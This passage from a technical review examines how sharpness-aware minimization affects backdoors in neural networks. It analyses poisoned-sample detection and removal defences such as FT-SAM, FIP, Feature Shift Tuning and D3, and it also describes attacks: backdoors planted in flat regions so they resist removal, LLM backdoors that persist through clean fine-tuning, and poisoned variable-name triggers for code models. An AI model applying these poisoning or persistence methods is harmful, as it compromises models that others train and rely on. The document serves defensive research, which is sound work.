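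Two teams with members in common published these results in 2023 and 2024. The apparently contradictory results are compatible if SAM strengthens the features that lower the loss on whatever data it is given. The trigger lowers the loss on poisoned data but not on clean data. Each half of this explanation has decent evidence, but nobody seems to have tested both in one experiment.

### Stronger trigger neurons

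Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, wanted to strengthen the backdoor so that poisoned images would be easier to detect. A defender with a suspect dataset can train a network on it, record the network's activations for every training image, and flag images whose activations stand out. This works poorly if the attacker poisoned few images or used a faint trigger. Over a range of attacks and detectors, at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%, detection performance had a correlation of 0.71 with the average trigger-activated change (TAC) of the two neurons that react most to the trigger.

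A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't raise the poisoning rate but can choose the optimizer, so Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 with SAM, at a radius ρ of 0.1. The trigger neurons had clearly higher TAC and larger weights than after ordinary training, while TAC was lower in some of the other neurons. The networks also separated their classes more cleanly. The silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of separation, rose from 0.19 to 0.32 for BadNets and from 0.28 to 0.54 for SSBA, an attack whose faint trigger differs from image to image.

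The plots behind the TAC result rank the neurons of each network separately. They show that the response to the trigger is more concentrated in the top neurons after SAM training. They don't show that SAM raised the TAC of any particular neuron, because the tenth-ranked neuron in the SAM network is not the same neuron as the tenth-ranked one in the ordinary network.

### Proposition 3.1

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, for a network with two layers and two classes. Its output is

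f = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(⟨wⱼ, x̃⟩)

Here x̃ is a poisoned image, wⱼ is the vector of incoming weights of neuron j, aⱼ is its outgoing weight, and σ is the ReLU function. The attacker's label is class 0, so training on x̃ pushes f down. A neuron with a negative aⱼ lowers f whenever it is active.

Proposition 3.1 says that one SAM step raises the neuron's input ⟨wⱼ, x̃⟩ more than one SGD step does if the neuron is active and

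aⱼ σ′(⟨wⱼ, x̃⟩) < −σ(⟨wⱼ, x̃⟩) / ((1 − ℓ′)‖∇f‖²)

where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to f, a number between 0 and 1. For an active neuron σ′ is 1, so the condition says that aⱼ has to be negative enough.

The condition follows from a short calculation. An ordinary step changes the neuron's input by −ηℓ′aⱼ‖x̃‖², where η is the learning rate. SAM first moves the weights so as to raise the loss, and to first order in ρ this has two effects:

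1. The network becomes less sure of the attacker's label, so ℓ′ rises by ρℓ′(1 − ℓ′)‖∇f‖. This enlarges the step.
2. The outgoing weight aⱼ rises by ρσ(⟨wⱼ, x̃⟩)/‖∇f‖. If aⱼ is negative, this brings it closer to zero and makes the step smaller.

The first effect outweighs the second exactly when the condition holds.

Suppose x̃ has length 1 and two neurons have an activation of 1 on it, with outgoing weights of −2 and −0.1. Then f is −2.1, ℓ′ is about 0.11 and ‖∇f‖² is about 6.0, so the threshold is about −0.19. SAM raises the first neuron's input more than SGD would, and the second neuron's input less. This resembles the pattern in the TAC measurements, where the strong trigger neurons gain and some of the others lose.

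Zhang and colleagues conclude that the neurons satisfying the condition are backdoor neurons, but the condition doesn't refer to a trigger. If x̃ were a clean image of class 0, the same calculation would show that SAM strengthens the neurons that recognise ordinary members of that class. The proposition therefore describes a general tendency of SAM to strengthen neurons that already push the output strongly towards the training label. This makes it less specific to backdoors than Zhang and colleagues suggest, and more useful as support for the idea that SAM strengthens whatever lowers the loss.

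It also leaves out a good deal of real training:

- It compares single steps from the same weights, so it can't say whether SGD catches up later.
- It computes the perturbation from one poisoned image. At a poisoning rate of 5%, about 95% of a typical batch is clean, and SAM uses one perturbation for the whole batch.
- It concerns a neuron's response to the triggered image alone, whereas TAC compares it with the response to the clean version. If both rise equally, TAC stays the same.
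- It ignores momentum, normalisation layers and everything else that a ResNet18 has and a two-layer network lacks.

### Detecting poisoned images

To test whether the stronger backdoor helps a defender, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with each of ten attacks. They then ran five existing detectors on the features of a normally trained network and on those of a SAM-trained one. They also rescaled the SAM-trained network's features, because SAM had increased the spread among clean images of the same class. The rescaling used a small clean reference set of 250 test images per class.

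The true-positive rate is the share of poisoned images that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. The table gives the average change over the ten attacks, in percentage points.

| Detector | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spectre | +29.8 | −1.8 |
| SCAn | +3.2 | 0.0 |
| Spectral Signatures | +24.2 | −1.3 |
| Activation Clustering | +29.2 | +4.0 |
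| Beatrix | +85.5 | −2.3 |

The mean gain in the true-positive rate is 34.38 points, the figure in the paper's abstract. Half of it comes from Beatrix, which hardly worked on normally trained networks, where it flagged 13.6% of the poisoned images on average and about 5% of the clean ones. Without Beatrix, the mean gain is still 21.6 points.

SAM accounts for more of the gain than rescaling does. In a test of two of the detectors on the BadNets and Blended attacks, the average true-positive rate was 41% with neither change, 57% with rescaling alone, 89% with SAM alone and 96% with both.

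For Activation Clustering, the higher detection rate can come with many more false positives. On BadNets, the detector already found 96.8% of the poisoned images without SAM and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the clean ones. With SAM, it found 95.4% and wrongly flagged 13.3%. In a dataset of 50,000 images, that means discarding about 6,300 clean images to catch 2,400 poisoned ones.

SAM also can't create a strong backdoor when very little of the data is poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the average attack success rate (ASR) was only 31.8%, and the average true-positive rate stayed below 60% even with SAM.

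### Fine-tuning with SAM on clean images

Zhu and colleagues instead assumed that the defender has a backdoored network and a few clean images. Their method, FT-SAM, fine-tunes all the weights with a variant of SAM that perturbs large weights more, because trigger neurons tend to have large weights.

Ordinary SAM allows any perturbation ε up to length ρ. FT-SAM measures each weight's perturbation relative to the weight itself. With T = diag(|w₁|, |w₂|, …), a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, the constraint is

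‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ

To find the perturbation that raises the loss most, write ε = Tu. The constraint becomes ‖u‖ ≤ ρ, and for small changes the loss rises by uᵀTg, where g is the gradient. The best u points in the direction of Tg and has length ρ. Multiplying it by T gives

ε = ρT²g / ‖Tg‖

For two weights w = (2, 0.1) with gradient g = (1, 1), T²g is (4, 0.01), so FT-SAM perturbs the first weight 400 times as much as the second. Ordinary SAM would perturb both equally. The first weight is only 20 times as large as the second, so its perturbation relative to its size is still 20 times the second's.

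FT-SAM recomputes T and ε for every batch of clean images. The rest of each step is the same as in ordinary SAM.

On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues used ρ = 2, while Foret and colleagues recommend 0.05 for ordinary SAM. The two values aren't directly comparable, because Zhu and colleagues' ρ limits relative changes summed over about 11 million weights. If all the weights changed by the same proportion, each would change by about 0.06%.

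The defender has 5% of the clean training images, or 2,500, and trains for 100 epochs (about 1,000 steps) with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 256. Vanilla fine-tuning uses the same learning rate and number of epochs, so it requires half as many gradient computations. The table shows the ASR for PreAct-ResNet18 at a poisoning rate of 10%.

| Attack | Before | Vanilla fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
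|---|---|---|---|
| LF (smooth, low-frequency pattern) | 99.06% | 93.89% | 3.81% |
| SSBA (faint, different for each image) | 97.07% | 90.04% | 2.80% |
| Blended | 97.71% | 82.22% | 4.91% |
| Input-aware (generated for each image) | 98.35% | 65.85% | 1.07% |
| Trojan | 99.99% | 35.50% | 4.12% |
| Mean of the other five | 92.98% | 4.12% | 1.59% |
| **Mean of all ten** | **95.71%** | **38.81%** | **2.47%** |

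The 38.81% average for vanilla fine-tuning mixes successes and failures, and few of the individual values are close to it. Vanilla fine-tuning is nearly enough against five of the ten attacks. SAM mainly helps against the other five, where FT-SAM lowers the ASR to under 5% every time.

Some of the vanilla fine-tuning results are also erratic. The Trojan backdoor's ASR after vanilla fine-tuning was 99.70% with 1% of the clean images, 35.50% with 5%, and 99.61% with 10%. More clean data shouldn't protect a backdoor, so the 35.50% may be a lucky run.

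FT-SAM was much steadier. With only 1% of the training images (500), its average ASR over the ten attacks was 2.2%, compared with 48.3% for vanilla fine-tuning. These runs last about 200 steps, which suggests that each FT-SAM step weakens the backdoor much more than an ordinary step does.

With 5% of the data, FT-SAM raised average clean accuracy from 91.24% to 92.10%, mainly because two of the backdoored networks had started at only about 84.5%. The average for the other eight fell by about half a percentage point. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, average clean accuracy fell from 56.35% to 52.18%. Other researchers have disputed how much FT-SAM lowers accuracy.

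### Why the effects are opposite

When the training set contains poisoned images, responding to the trigger helps a network predict the labels those images were given, and SAM strengthens that response. In fine-tuning on clean images, no image contains the trigger, so a strong response to it does not reduce the loss. Zhang and colleagues found that SAM enlarges the weights of trigger neurons, while Zhu and colleagues found that it shrinks them in FT-SAM. Zhang and colleagues give much the same explanation for this difference, attributing it to the poisoned images in their own training set.

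If the trigger merely doesn't help reduce the clean loss, that alone doesn't make SAM change the trigger neurons' weights. For the backdoor to disappear, something has to reduce those weights.

The toy model with one trigger weight shows what that could be. As before, the weight for the ordinary feature is a = 4, the trigger weight is b = 0.6, and the trigger strength is t. The table gives the gradient for b on three images, first at the current weights and then at the point SAM reaches with ρ = 0.05.

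| Image | Ordinary gradient | SAM gradient | Effect of SAM on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered cat labelled "aeroplane", t = 10 | −1.19 | −1.83 | rises 53% faster |
| Clean cat with a weak response, t = 0.5 | 0.0121 | 0.0127 | falls 6% faster |
| Clean cat with no response, t = 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

SAM speeds up the changes the ordinary gradient is already making. If the trigger neuron responds weakly to clean images of aeroplanes, the attacker's target class, SAM should therefore strengthen the backdoor even though every training image is clean.

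The 6% effect in the second row is small, but it grows with the radius. At ρ = 0.5, b falls about 70% faster. SAM speeds up this fall mostly by worsening a, the weight for ordinary recognition, which lowers the network's confidence that the image shows a cat. The larger error produces a larger gradient for every weight that contributed to it, including b.

Measurements on real networks fit this account reasonably well. Zhu and colleagues found much larger gradients at the perturbed weights than in vanilla fine-tuning, and the neurons with the highest TAC had the largest gradients. The weights of those neurons also shrank most. Trigger neurons must therefore have some effect on the clean loss, at least once SAM has moved the weights away from the minimum.

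*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) offers related evidence from language models, though it did not use SAM. The ASR of a BadNets-style backdoor fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean film reviews. The researchers then designed a trigger whose gradient was better aligned with that of the clean task, and this backdoor kept an ASR of 100% through the same fine-tuning. Training on clean data can apparently support a backdoor as well as weaken it.

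*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) cites work by Baek and colleagues showing that SAM makes networks more robust to noisy labels. This is probably consistent with the explanation, even though most poisoned images also carry wrong labels. Unlike random errors, those labels can be predicted from a shared trigger, so learning the trigger lowers the training loss just as learning any other useful feature does.

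The main weakness of the evidence is that the two image studies differ in much more than the data. Zhang and colleagues trained networks from scratch with ordinary SAM at a radius of 0.1, while Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned already trained networks with adaptive SAM at a radius of 2. Any of these differences could contribute to the opposite results.

A direct test would fine-tune three pairs of copies of one backdoored network on the same images, using SGD for one copy in each pair and SAM for the other. For the first pair, all the images are clean. For the second, 5% carry the trigger and the attacker's label, and for the third, 5% carry the trigger and their correct label. Because all the copies start from the same weights, one can track each neuron's TAC individually. If the explanation is right, SAM should raise the TAC of trigger neurons more than SGD does in the second pair and lower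 it more in the other two. The drop should be largest in the third pair, where the loss penalizes the response to the trigger.

### Flatness, large weights or simply larger steps

FT-SAM could remove backdoors by finding a flatter minimum, as its name suggests, or by changing the large weights that carry the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues seem to have shifted from the first explanation to the second. The abstract of their first version, from April 2023, said that backdoor-related neurons "fail to escape the local minimum" during vanilla fine-tuning, while the version published at ICCV says that vanilla fine-tuning only slightly perturbs these neurons. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) also describes FT-SAM as suppressing backdoor-sensitive parameters and does not mention flat minima.

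Zhu and colleagues report weights and gradients but not curvature, so it is unclear whether their repaired networks are flatter. Using SAM doesn't guarantee that they are. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Zhuang and colleagues showed in 2022 that SAM doesn't always favour flat minima.

Two further experiments by Zhu and colleagues help to distinguish between the possibilities. In one, they replaced the adaptive constraint with ordinary SAM at a radius of 0.5. In the other, they dropped SAM and added a penalty γ‖w‖² to the loss, which shrinks all the weights. They tested the penalty on six attacks (BadNets, Blended, Input-aware, LF, SSBA and Trojan), and the averages for those six are below.

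| Fine-tuning method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 92.2% | 61.5% |
| Weight penalty, γ = 0.005 | 91.7% | 12.2% |
| Weight penalty, γ = 0.01 | 89.9% | 6.5% |
| Ordinary SAM | 91.2% | 5.3% |
| FT-SAM | 92.4% | 3.1% |

Shrinking the weights removes most of the backdoor without any search for a flat minimum. At γ = 0.005, accuracy is half a point lower than with vanilla fine-tuning, but the LF backdoor still has an ASR of 33.1%. At γ = 0.05, accuracy falls to between 28% and 49%. Zhu and colleagues rightly point out that the best penalty differs between attacks, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tune it.

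The adaptive constraint matters less than one would expect from the reasoning behind it. Over all ten attacks, ordinary SAM lowers the average ASR to 4.19%, achieving 95% of FT-SAM's improvement over vanilla fine-tuning. The constraint mostly helps preserve accuracy, though it also helps against Trojan, where ordinary SAM leaves an ASR of 14.02%. These results don't rule out the large-weights explanation, because ordinary SAM also tends to perturb neurons with large weights more than others.

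A third possibility is that SAM removes backdoors because its steps are larger. Vanilla fine-tuning stalls when gradients are near zero. SAM first moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, however small the gradient is, and then computes its second gradient at that point, where the loss is no longer flat. For example, on a parabola with curvature 50 and its minimum at 0, a weight at 0.001 has a gradient of 0.05. With ρ = 0.05, SAM takes the gradient at 0.051, where it is 2.55, or 51 times as large.

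A higher learning rate would also enlarge the steps, and Sha and colleagues showed that this alone can remove a Blended backdoor. The weight penalty may work partly in the same way. In a layer followed by normalisation, shrinking a neuron's weights leaves the normalised output unchanged but increases the gradient, so the same learning rate changes the direction of the weights more. One could test how much of FT-SAM's success comes from larger steps by raising the learning rate of vanilla fine-tuning until the weights move as far as they do with FT-SAM, then comparing the ASRs.

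### Backdoors planted with SAM

Research on attacks provides the best evidence that flatness plays some part. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) tried to plant backdoors in flat regions, so that fine-tuning would struggle to move the weights out. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger, using either SGD or SAM, and then tried to remove the backdoor with 5% of the data. The table shows the ASR after the attempted removal.

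| Removal method | Planted with SGD | Planted with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla fine-tuning, learning rate 0.005 | 14.08% | 28.6% |
| Vanilla fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 1.79% | 3.14% |
| FT-SAM, learning rate 0.005 | 2.5% | 99.99% |

Training with SAM made the backdoor somewhat harder to remove by vanilla fine-tuning and completely resistant to FT-SAM. The large-weights explanation can't easily account for this. According to Zhang and colleagues, SAM training on poisoned data enlarges the weights of trigger neurons, so FT-SAM should perturb them even more and remove the backdoor more easily.

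Flatness is a better explanation. If the network already sits in a region where small perturbations hardly raise the loss, the second gradient in each SAM step is also small, and the weights barely move. Switching to SGD may disturb the network more, because SGD can leave the flat region for a sharper minimum that fits the 2,500 clean images more closely. The clean accuracy results are consistent with this. Vanilla fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.005 lowered clean accuracy from 90.20% to 87.59%, while FT-SAM left it at 90.49%.

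One run with one attack is limited evidence. The network that Pham and colleagues list as trained with SAM also has the same clean accuracy (90.20%) and ASR (100%) as one that they list elsewhere as trained without it. This may be a coincidence, but it is another reason to repeat the experiment.

Their full attack adds a second stage. After planting the backdoor with SAM, they continue training on clean images at a low learning rate of 0.001, with a penalty that keeps the important weights near their backdoored values. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets backdoor then kept an ASR of 100% against all the fine-tuning defences they tried, including vanilla fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01. When they left SAM out of the first stage, FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 6.13%. The attack was less robust on ten classes of ImageNet, where FT-SAM reduced the ASR of a Blended backdoor to 46.79%.

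These results suggest a way to separate the effect of flatness on backdoor removal from the effect of perturbing large weights. One could reverse FT-SAM's constraint so that it perturbs small weights most, and adjust the radius until the weights move as far from their starting values as they do under standard FT-SAM. If this removes backdoors just as reliably, the emphasis on large weights is unnecessary. Measuring the curvature of the clean loss before and after each run, relative to the size of the weights, would show whether the repaired networks are flatter.

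### SAM and language models

Almost all of this evidence comes from small image classifiers, and SAM seems to have been used little so far against backdoors in language models. A recent paper, *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), instead uses SAM in an attack on models that process program code. The trigger is a set of new variable names chosen to suit each piece of code, and the attacker publishes the altered code hoping that somebody will train on it.

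Because the attacker doesn't know what else will be in the victim's training data, Chang and colleagues train a substitute model on public code with SAM and search for variable names that make it produce the output they want. They reason that a model in a flat region relies on features common to many collections of code, so names that work on it should also work on models trained on other code. The victim's model, which ends up with the backdoor, is trained in the ordinary way, without SAM.

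When the victim's data came from a different collection, the attack had an average ASR of 80.1%, or 73.2% after the victim applied a defence. It did better than earlier attacks that also adapt the trigger to each piece of code. But Chang and colleagues also replaced those attacks' greedy search with one that optimises all the names together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to SAM.

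## Other fine-tuning methods that seek flatter or more distant weights

FT-SAM may remove backdoors because it finds flatter weights, or just because it moves the weights further from their backdoored values. Other fine-tuning methods directly target either flatness or distance, which makes the two explanations easier to compare.

The methods designed for flatness lower the attack success rate (ASR), but the part that seeks flatness seems to contribute little. There is better evidence that moving away from the backdoored weights helps, especially when the attacker has planted the backdoor in a flat region. Even then, which weights move seems to matter at least as much as how far they move.

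### Natural gradient fine-tuning

In 2023, Karim and colleagues proposed retraining only the last layer of a backdoored network, which has 5,120 weights in their CIFAR-10 classifier. They replaced the ordinary gradient step with a natural gradient step,

θ ← θ − αF⁻¹∇L

where α is the learning rate and F is the Fisher information matrix, an estimate of the curvature. To compute F, take the gradient g of the log-probability that the network gives an image's correct label, form the matrix ggᵀ, and average it over the clean images.

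Multiplying the gradient by F⁻¹ evens out progress across directions with different curvature. At a learning rate of 0.01, an ordinary gradient descent step covers 50% of the distance to the minimum in a direction with curvature 50, but only 2% in a direction with curvature 2. If F equals the true curvature, a natural gradient step covers the same share, α, in both directions.

The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning on 1% of the clean training images. All four backdoors started at 100%.

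| Method | BadNets | Blended | Trojan | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, last layer, 100 epochs | 98.27% | 97.29% | 96.25% | 93.58% |
| SGD, last layer, 2,500 epochs | 82.34% | 7.13% | 86.18% | 57.13% |
| SGD, all layers, 100 epochs | 4.87% | 4.77% | 3.78% | 4.73% |
| Natural gradient, last layer, 100 epochs | 1.86% | 0.38% | 2.64% | 1.17% |

Karim and colleagues explain the last row by saying that natural gradient descent is more likely to escape sharp minima. The parabola example suggests the opposite. If F equals the curvature λ, every step multiplies the weight by 1 − α regardless of sharpness, so natural gradient descent can settle in minima that are too sharp for SGD to stay in.

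A simpler explanation is that the natural gradient steps were much larger. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.999, the gradient has a size of about 0.001 and F is about 0.000001, so the natural gradient is around 1,000. In practice, 500 images are too few to make a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix invertible, so one has to add a small constant to the diagonal of F. With a constant of 0.001, the step is still about 1,000 times as large as an ordinary gradient step.

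Results with ordinary gradients support this explanation. Training the last layer for 2,500 epochs with SGD removed most of the Blended backdoor. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, also retrained only the last layer, but at learning rates of 0.3 to 0.7, while Karim and colleagues used 0.01. At a poisoning rate of 10%, this lowered the ASR to below 5% for BadNets, Blended and SSBA, so the last layer may simply need larger steps.

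### The Fisher trace as a penalty on curvature

Fisher Information guided Purification (FIP), which Karim and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds flatness to the loss itself. It minimises

L(θ) + η_F Tr(F) + (η_r/2) Σᵢ F̄ᵢᵢ(θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²

on clean images. L is the ordinary loss, and η_F and η_r set the strength of the two penalties (0.001 and 5 on CIFAR-10). The second term penalises curvature. The third protects clean accuracy by holding each weight θᵢ near its backdoored value θ̄ᵢ. F̄ᵢᵢ is the average squared gradient for that weight on clean images, computed once before fine-tuning, so the weights that matter most for clean images are the most expensive to move.

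Karim and colleagues really want to penalise the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, but computing it at every step would take too long. They replace it in two stages:

λ_max(H) ≤ Tr(H) ≈ Tr(F)

The trace of F takes little compute to calculate because the trace of ggᵀ is the squared length of g. For example, if g = (3, 4), the trace of ggᵀ is 25. Tr(F) is therefore the average squared length of the per-image gradients, so calculating it requires no second derivatives.

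The inequality holds if the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, but it can fail otherwise. For example, eigenvalues of 5 and −4 give a trace of 1, which is less than the largest eigenvalue. A neural network's loss usually has some negative curvature, though this tends to be small near a minimum.

Approximating the curvature with the Fisher matrix is less safe. The two match when the labels occur as often as the network's probabilities predict, but Karim and colleagues use the actual labels of a few hundred images that the network already fits. With the logistic loss, the curvature with respect to the output is p(1 − p) and the squared gradient is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct label. These are equal at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.99 they are 0.0099 and 0.0001, so the Fisher estimate is 99 times too small. On well-fitted images, the penalty therefore mainly limits the size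 of the gradients, which is a poor measure of the actual curvature.

### FIP on CIFAR-10

Karim and colleagues tested FIP against 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, with 500 clean images and 50 epochs of fine-tuning. On average, ASR fell by 95.86 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2.28. (The paper's text mistakenly swaps these two numbers.) In the same test, FT-SAM lowered ASR by 94.29 points and clean accuracy by 4.53, so FIP's main advantage is its higher accuracy.

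These averages need independent confirmation because the ASRs in the 2023 and 2024 papers match suspiciously, as the curvature figures do. Of the 13 attacks in both papers, nine have identical ASRs after FIP and after natural gradient fine-tuning, and three others differ only in the digits before the decimal point.

An experiment that removes one penalty at a time gives some idea of what each contributes. The table shows averages over eight attacks.

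| Version of FIP | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 99.7% | 91.9% |
| Both penalties | 1.5% | 89.6% |
| No curvature penalty | 4.6% | 90.0% |
| No accuracy penalty | 1.4% | 86.9% |

Fine-tuning without the curvature penalty achieves about 97% of the reduction in ASR. It might still flatten the network, but Karim and colleagues don't report the resulting curvature.

The accuracy penalty discourages movement away from the backdoored weights, yet dropping it hardly changes the ASR. This is only weak evidence against distance as the explanation, because the ASR was already low and the penalty still allows large changes to weights that barely affect predictions on clean images.

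All these versions use a faster form of FIP that rewrites each weight matrix as UΣVᵀ and trains only the singular values in Σ. In one example layer, this reduces the number of trainable parameters from 819,200 to 256. The distance a layer has moved is also easy to measure, because it equals the Euclidean norm of the changes to the layer's singular values, but Karim and colleagues don't report it.

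Low curvature on clean images doesn't guarantee that a backdoor is gone. In the toy model with one trigger weight, doubling both weights leaves every decision the same, including the wrong one on the triggered cat. But the network becomes more confident on clean images, and the curvature of the clean loss falls from 0.018 to 0.0003. A similar effect might explain why the repaired networks in the 2023 results appear flatter than a benign network (a largest eigenvalue of 2.7 against 20.1) despite being less accurate.

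### Penalising the gradient norm

Lin and colleagues also penalise gradients, because they had found larger gradients in backdoored networks than in a clean one during unlearning. Their defence has two stages. They first raise the loss on clean images until the network fails, note which weights changed most, and set those weights to zero in the original backdoored network. They then repair the network with what they call activeness-aware fine-tuning, which minimises

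L + λ‖∇L‖

on clean images, where λ is now the strength of the penalty. The gradient of ‖∇L‖ is Hg/‖g‖, where H is the Hessian and g = ∇L. Lin and colleagues avoid computing H by comparing the gradients at two nearby points:

Hg/‖g‖ ≈ (∇L(θ + rg/‖g‖) − ∇L(θ))/r

Adding λ times this to the ordinary gradient, and writing α for λ/r, gives the direction they use for each step:

(1 − α)∇L(θ) + α∇L(θ + rg/‖g‖)

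This is exactly sharpness-aware minimization with radius r when α = 1, and vanilla fine-tuning when α = 0. Activeness-aware fine-tuning mixes the two.

A gradient penalty favours flat regions only indirectly. The gradient is zero at the bottom of every minimum, sharp or flat, but training on small batches keeps the weights moving around the minimum, where gradients are larger if the minimum is sharper.

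Lin and colleagues report better results than earlier defences on eight attacks and three datasets. These results are weak evidence that flatness helps, because the method's first stage has already moved the suspect weights. For example, setting two weights of 0.3 and 0.4 to zero moves the network a distance of 0.5 in weight space before the gradient penalty has any effect.

### Low poisoning rates and Feature Shift Tuning

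The case for moving weights farther from their original values begins with the failure of ordinary fine-tuning on lightly poisoned networks. Min and colleagues poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of CIFAR-10, trained ResNet-18 networks on it, and then fine-tuned either all the weights or only the last layer. Both methods worked well when at least 10% of the images were poisoned. At 5% or less, both failed against the BadNets, Blended and SSBA attacks, even though less poison might be expected to produce a weaker backdoor. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues had similarly found that, among networks whose owners keep updating them, the most heavily poisoned lost their backdoors fastest.

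Min and colleagues looked for the reason in the features, the numbers that the earlier layers pass to the last one. They plotted the features of a Blended network in two dimensions. Triggered images formed their own cluster at a poisoning rate of 10%, but at 1% they were mixed with genuine images of the attacker's class.

For example, suppose the last layer scores "aeroplane" with the weights (3, 3), and clean aeroplanes have the features (1, 0), so they score 3. If triggered images have the features (0, 1), they also score 3, but setting the second weight to zero lowers their score to 0 without changing the score of clean aeroplanes. If triggered images have the features (1, 0.1), they score 3.3, and the same change lowers their score only to 3. The last layer then can't reject triggered images without also rejecting clean aeroplanes, so clean training keeps the backdoor in place.

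The plots cover one attack and use t-SNE, which doesn't preserve distances reliably. A further experiment gives stronger support. Min and colleagues replaced the last layer with random weights, then either trained the whole network or froze the new last layer and trained only the earlier ones. The table gives averages over four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
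|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 94.68% | 89.94% |
| Last layer only | 94.35% | 90.91% |
| All layers | 92.61% | 74.36% |
| New last layer, all layers trained | 93.64% | 52.60% |
| New last layer, frozen | 91.81% | 15.11% |

Both methods in the bottom two rows start with the last layer equally far from its backdoored weights. When the whole network could train, the backdoor often came back, even though the data were clean, so moving the last layer far at the start is evidently not enough. Freezing the random last layer forced the earlier layers to change their features and worked much better, although the LC attack, which leaves labels unchanged, still had an ASR of 64.97% at a poisoning rate of 1%.

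Feature Shift Tuning (FST), the method Min and colleagues built on these findings, trains all the weights but keeps pushing the last layer away from its old values. It starts with a random last layer w and minimises

L + α⟨w, w₀⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖

where w₀ is the backdoored last layer and α sets the strength of the push. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ is large when the two point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. Without the limit on length, training could lower the penalty indefinitely by making w longer. FST takes only ten epochs.

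### Distance-Driven Detoxification

In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (ICCV 2025), Wei, Liu and Zha tested the effect of distance more directly. They fine-tuned backdoored networks on all the clean training images, drew a straight line from the old weights to the new ones, and extended it to twice the distance. Between the old and new weights, the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label stayed low for WaNet, Input-aware and SSBA, but not for BadNets. Beyond the new weights, this loss rose substantially and the ASR fell, with little effect on the clean loss. This suggests that fine-tuning moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

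They explain the rise with a quadratic approximation. If d is the displacement produced by fine-tuning and t is the multiple of it that the network has moved, the loss on triggered images rises by about

½t²dᵀHd

where H is the Hessian of that loss at the backdoored weights. With a curvature of 10 along d, moving a distance of 0.2 raises the loss by 0.2. With a curvature of 0.1, the network has to move a distance of 2 for the same effect.

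The formula fits the curves only loosely, since a quadratic should already have reached a quarter of its final height at the fine-tuned weights. But it helps connect the two explanations. Karim and colleagues try to lower the curvature of the clean loss at the end of fine-tuning, while the distance a network has to travel depends on the curvature of the triggered loss at the start, and both could matter.

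The ideal version of Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3) finds the weights furthest from the backdoored ones whose clean loss is at most ε. In practice, Wei and colleagues minimise

−d(θ_s, θ_s,init) + λ max(0, L − ε)

with ε = 0.1 and λ = 10. Here d is the ordinary straight-line distance, and it covers only θ_s, the weights of the network's linear layers, while fine-tuning trains everything. They also restrict the length of θ_s, because doubling the weights of the last layer would add distance without changing any decision.

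In a ResNet, the only linear layer is the last one, so D3 turns out to be very close to FST. If both w and w₀ have length C, then

‖w − w₀‖² = 2C² − 2⟨w, w₀⟩

and maximising the distance is the same as minimising the inner product. The main differences are that FST starts from a random last layer and always tries to lower the clean loss, whereas D3 starts from the backdoored last layer and ignores the clean loss unless it exceeds ε.

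D3 also avoids the vanishing gradients that stall vanilla fine-tuning. The gradient of a straight-line distance has length 1 however well the network fits the clean images, so the last layer keeps moving until the clean loss stops it.

D3 lowered the average ASR from 96.91% to 0.46% across seven attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%, using 5% of the clean data. Vanilla fine-tuning left an average ASR of 38.86%, and FT-SAM left 3.91%. D3's average clean accuracy was 91.93%, about half a percentage point below FT-SAM's. At a poisoning rate of 1%, D3 left an ASR of 0.68% for BadNets and 0.24% for Blended.

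The result depends on how strictly the method limits the clean loss. When Wei and colleagues raised λ from 10 to 40, which penalizes exceeding that limit more heavily, the ASR of the Blended backdoor rose from 0.22% to 23.36%. One would expect this if moving the weights farther removes the backdoor, although they don't report how far each network's weights moved.

At 92% accuracy, ordinary mistakes alone should produce an ASR of nearly 1%, but after D3 the ASR was 0.04% for WaNet and zero for SIG, so the trigger may now push images away from the attacker's class.

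The toy model shows how this could happen. It starts at a = 4 and b = 0.6, and clean images have no trigger response. If the length of (a, b) stays fixed and the clean loss may rise to 0.1, the most distant point is about a = 2.25 and b = −3.36, where the trigger strongly favours "cat". But the distance also has a local maximum at b = +3.36, where the backdoor is stronger than at the start, so maximizing distance could move b in either direction. FST's penalty has the same two end points, but its random start makes it less likely to begin right between them. The real networks evidently moved in a useful direction, and it would help to know why.

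### Backdoors planted in flat regions

The most informative comparison uses networks whose loss an attacker has already flattened. Wei and colleagues planted backdoors using sharpness-aware minimization at several radii, expecting a larger radius to give a flatter region, and then tried to remove the backdoors. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) at the smallest and largest radii.

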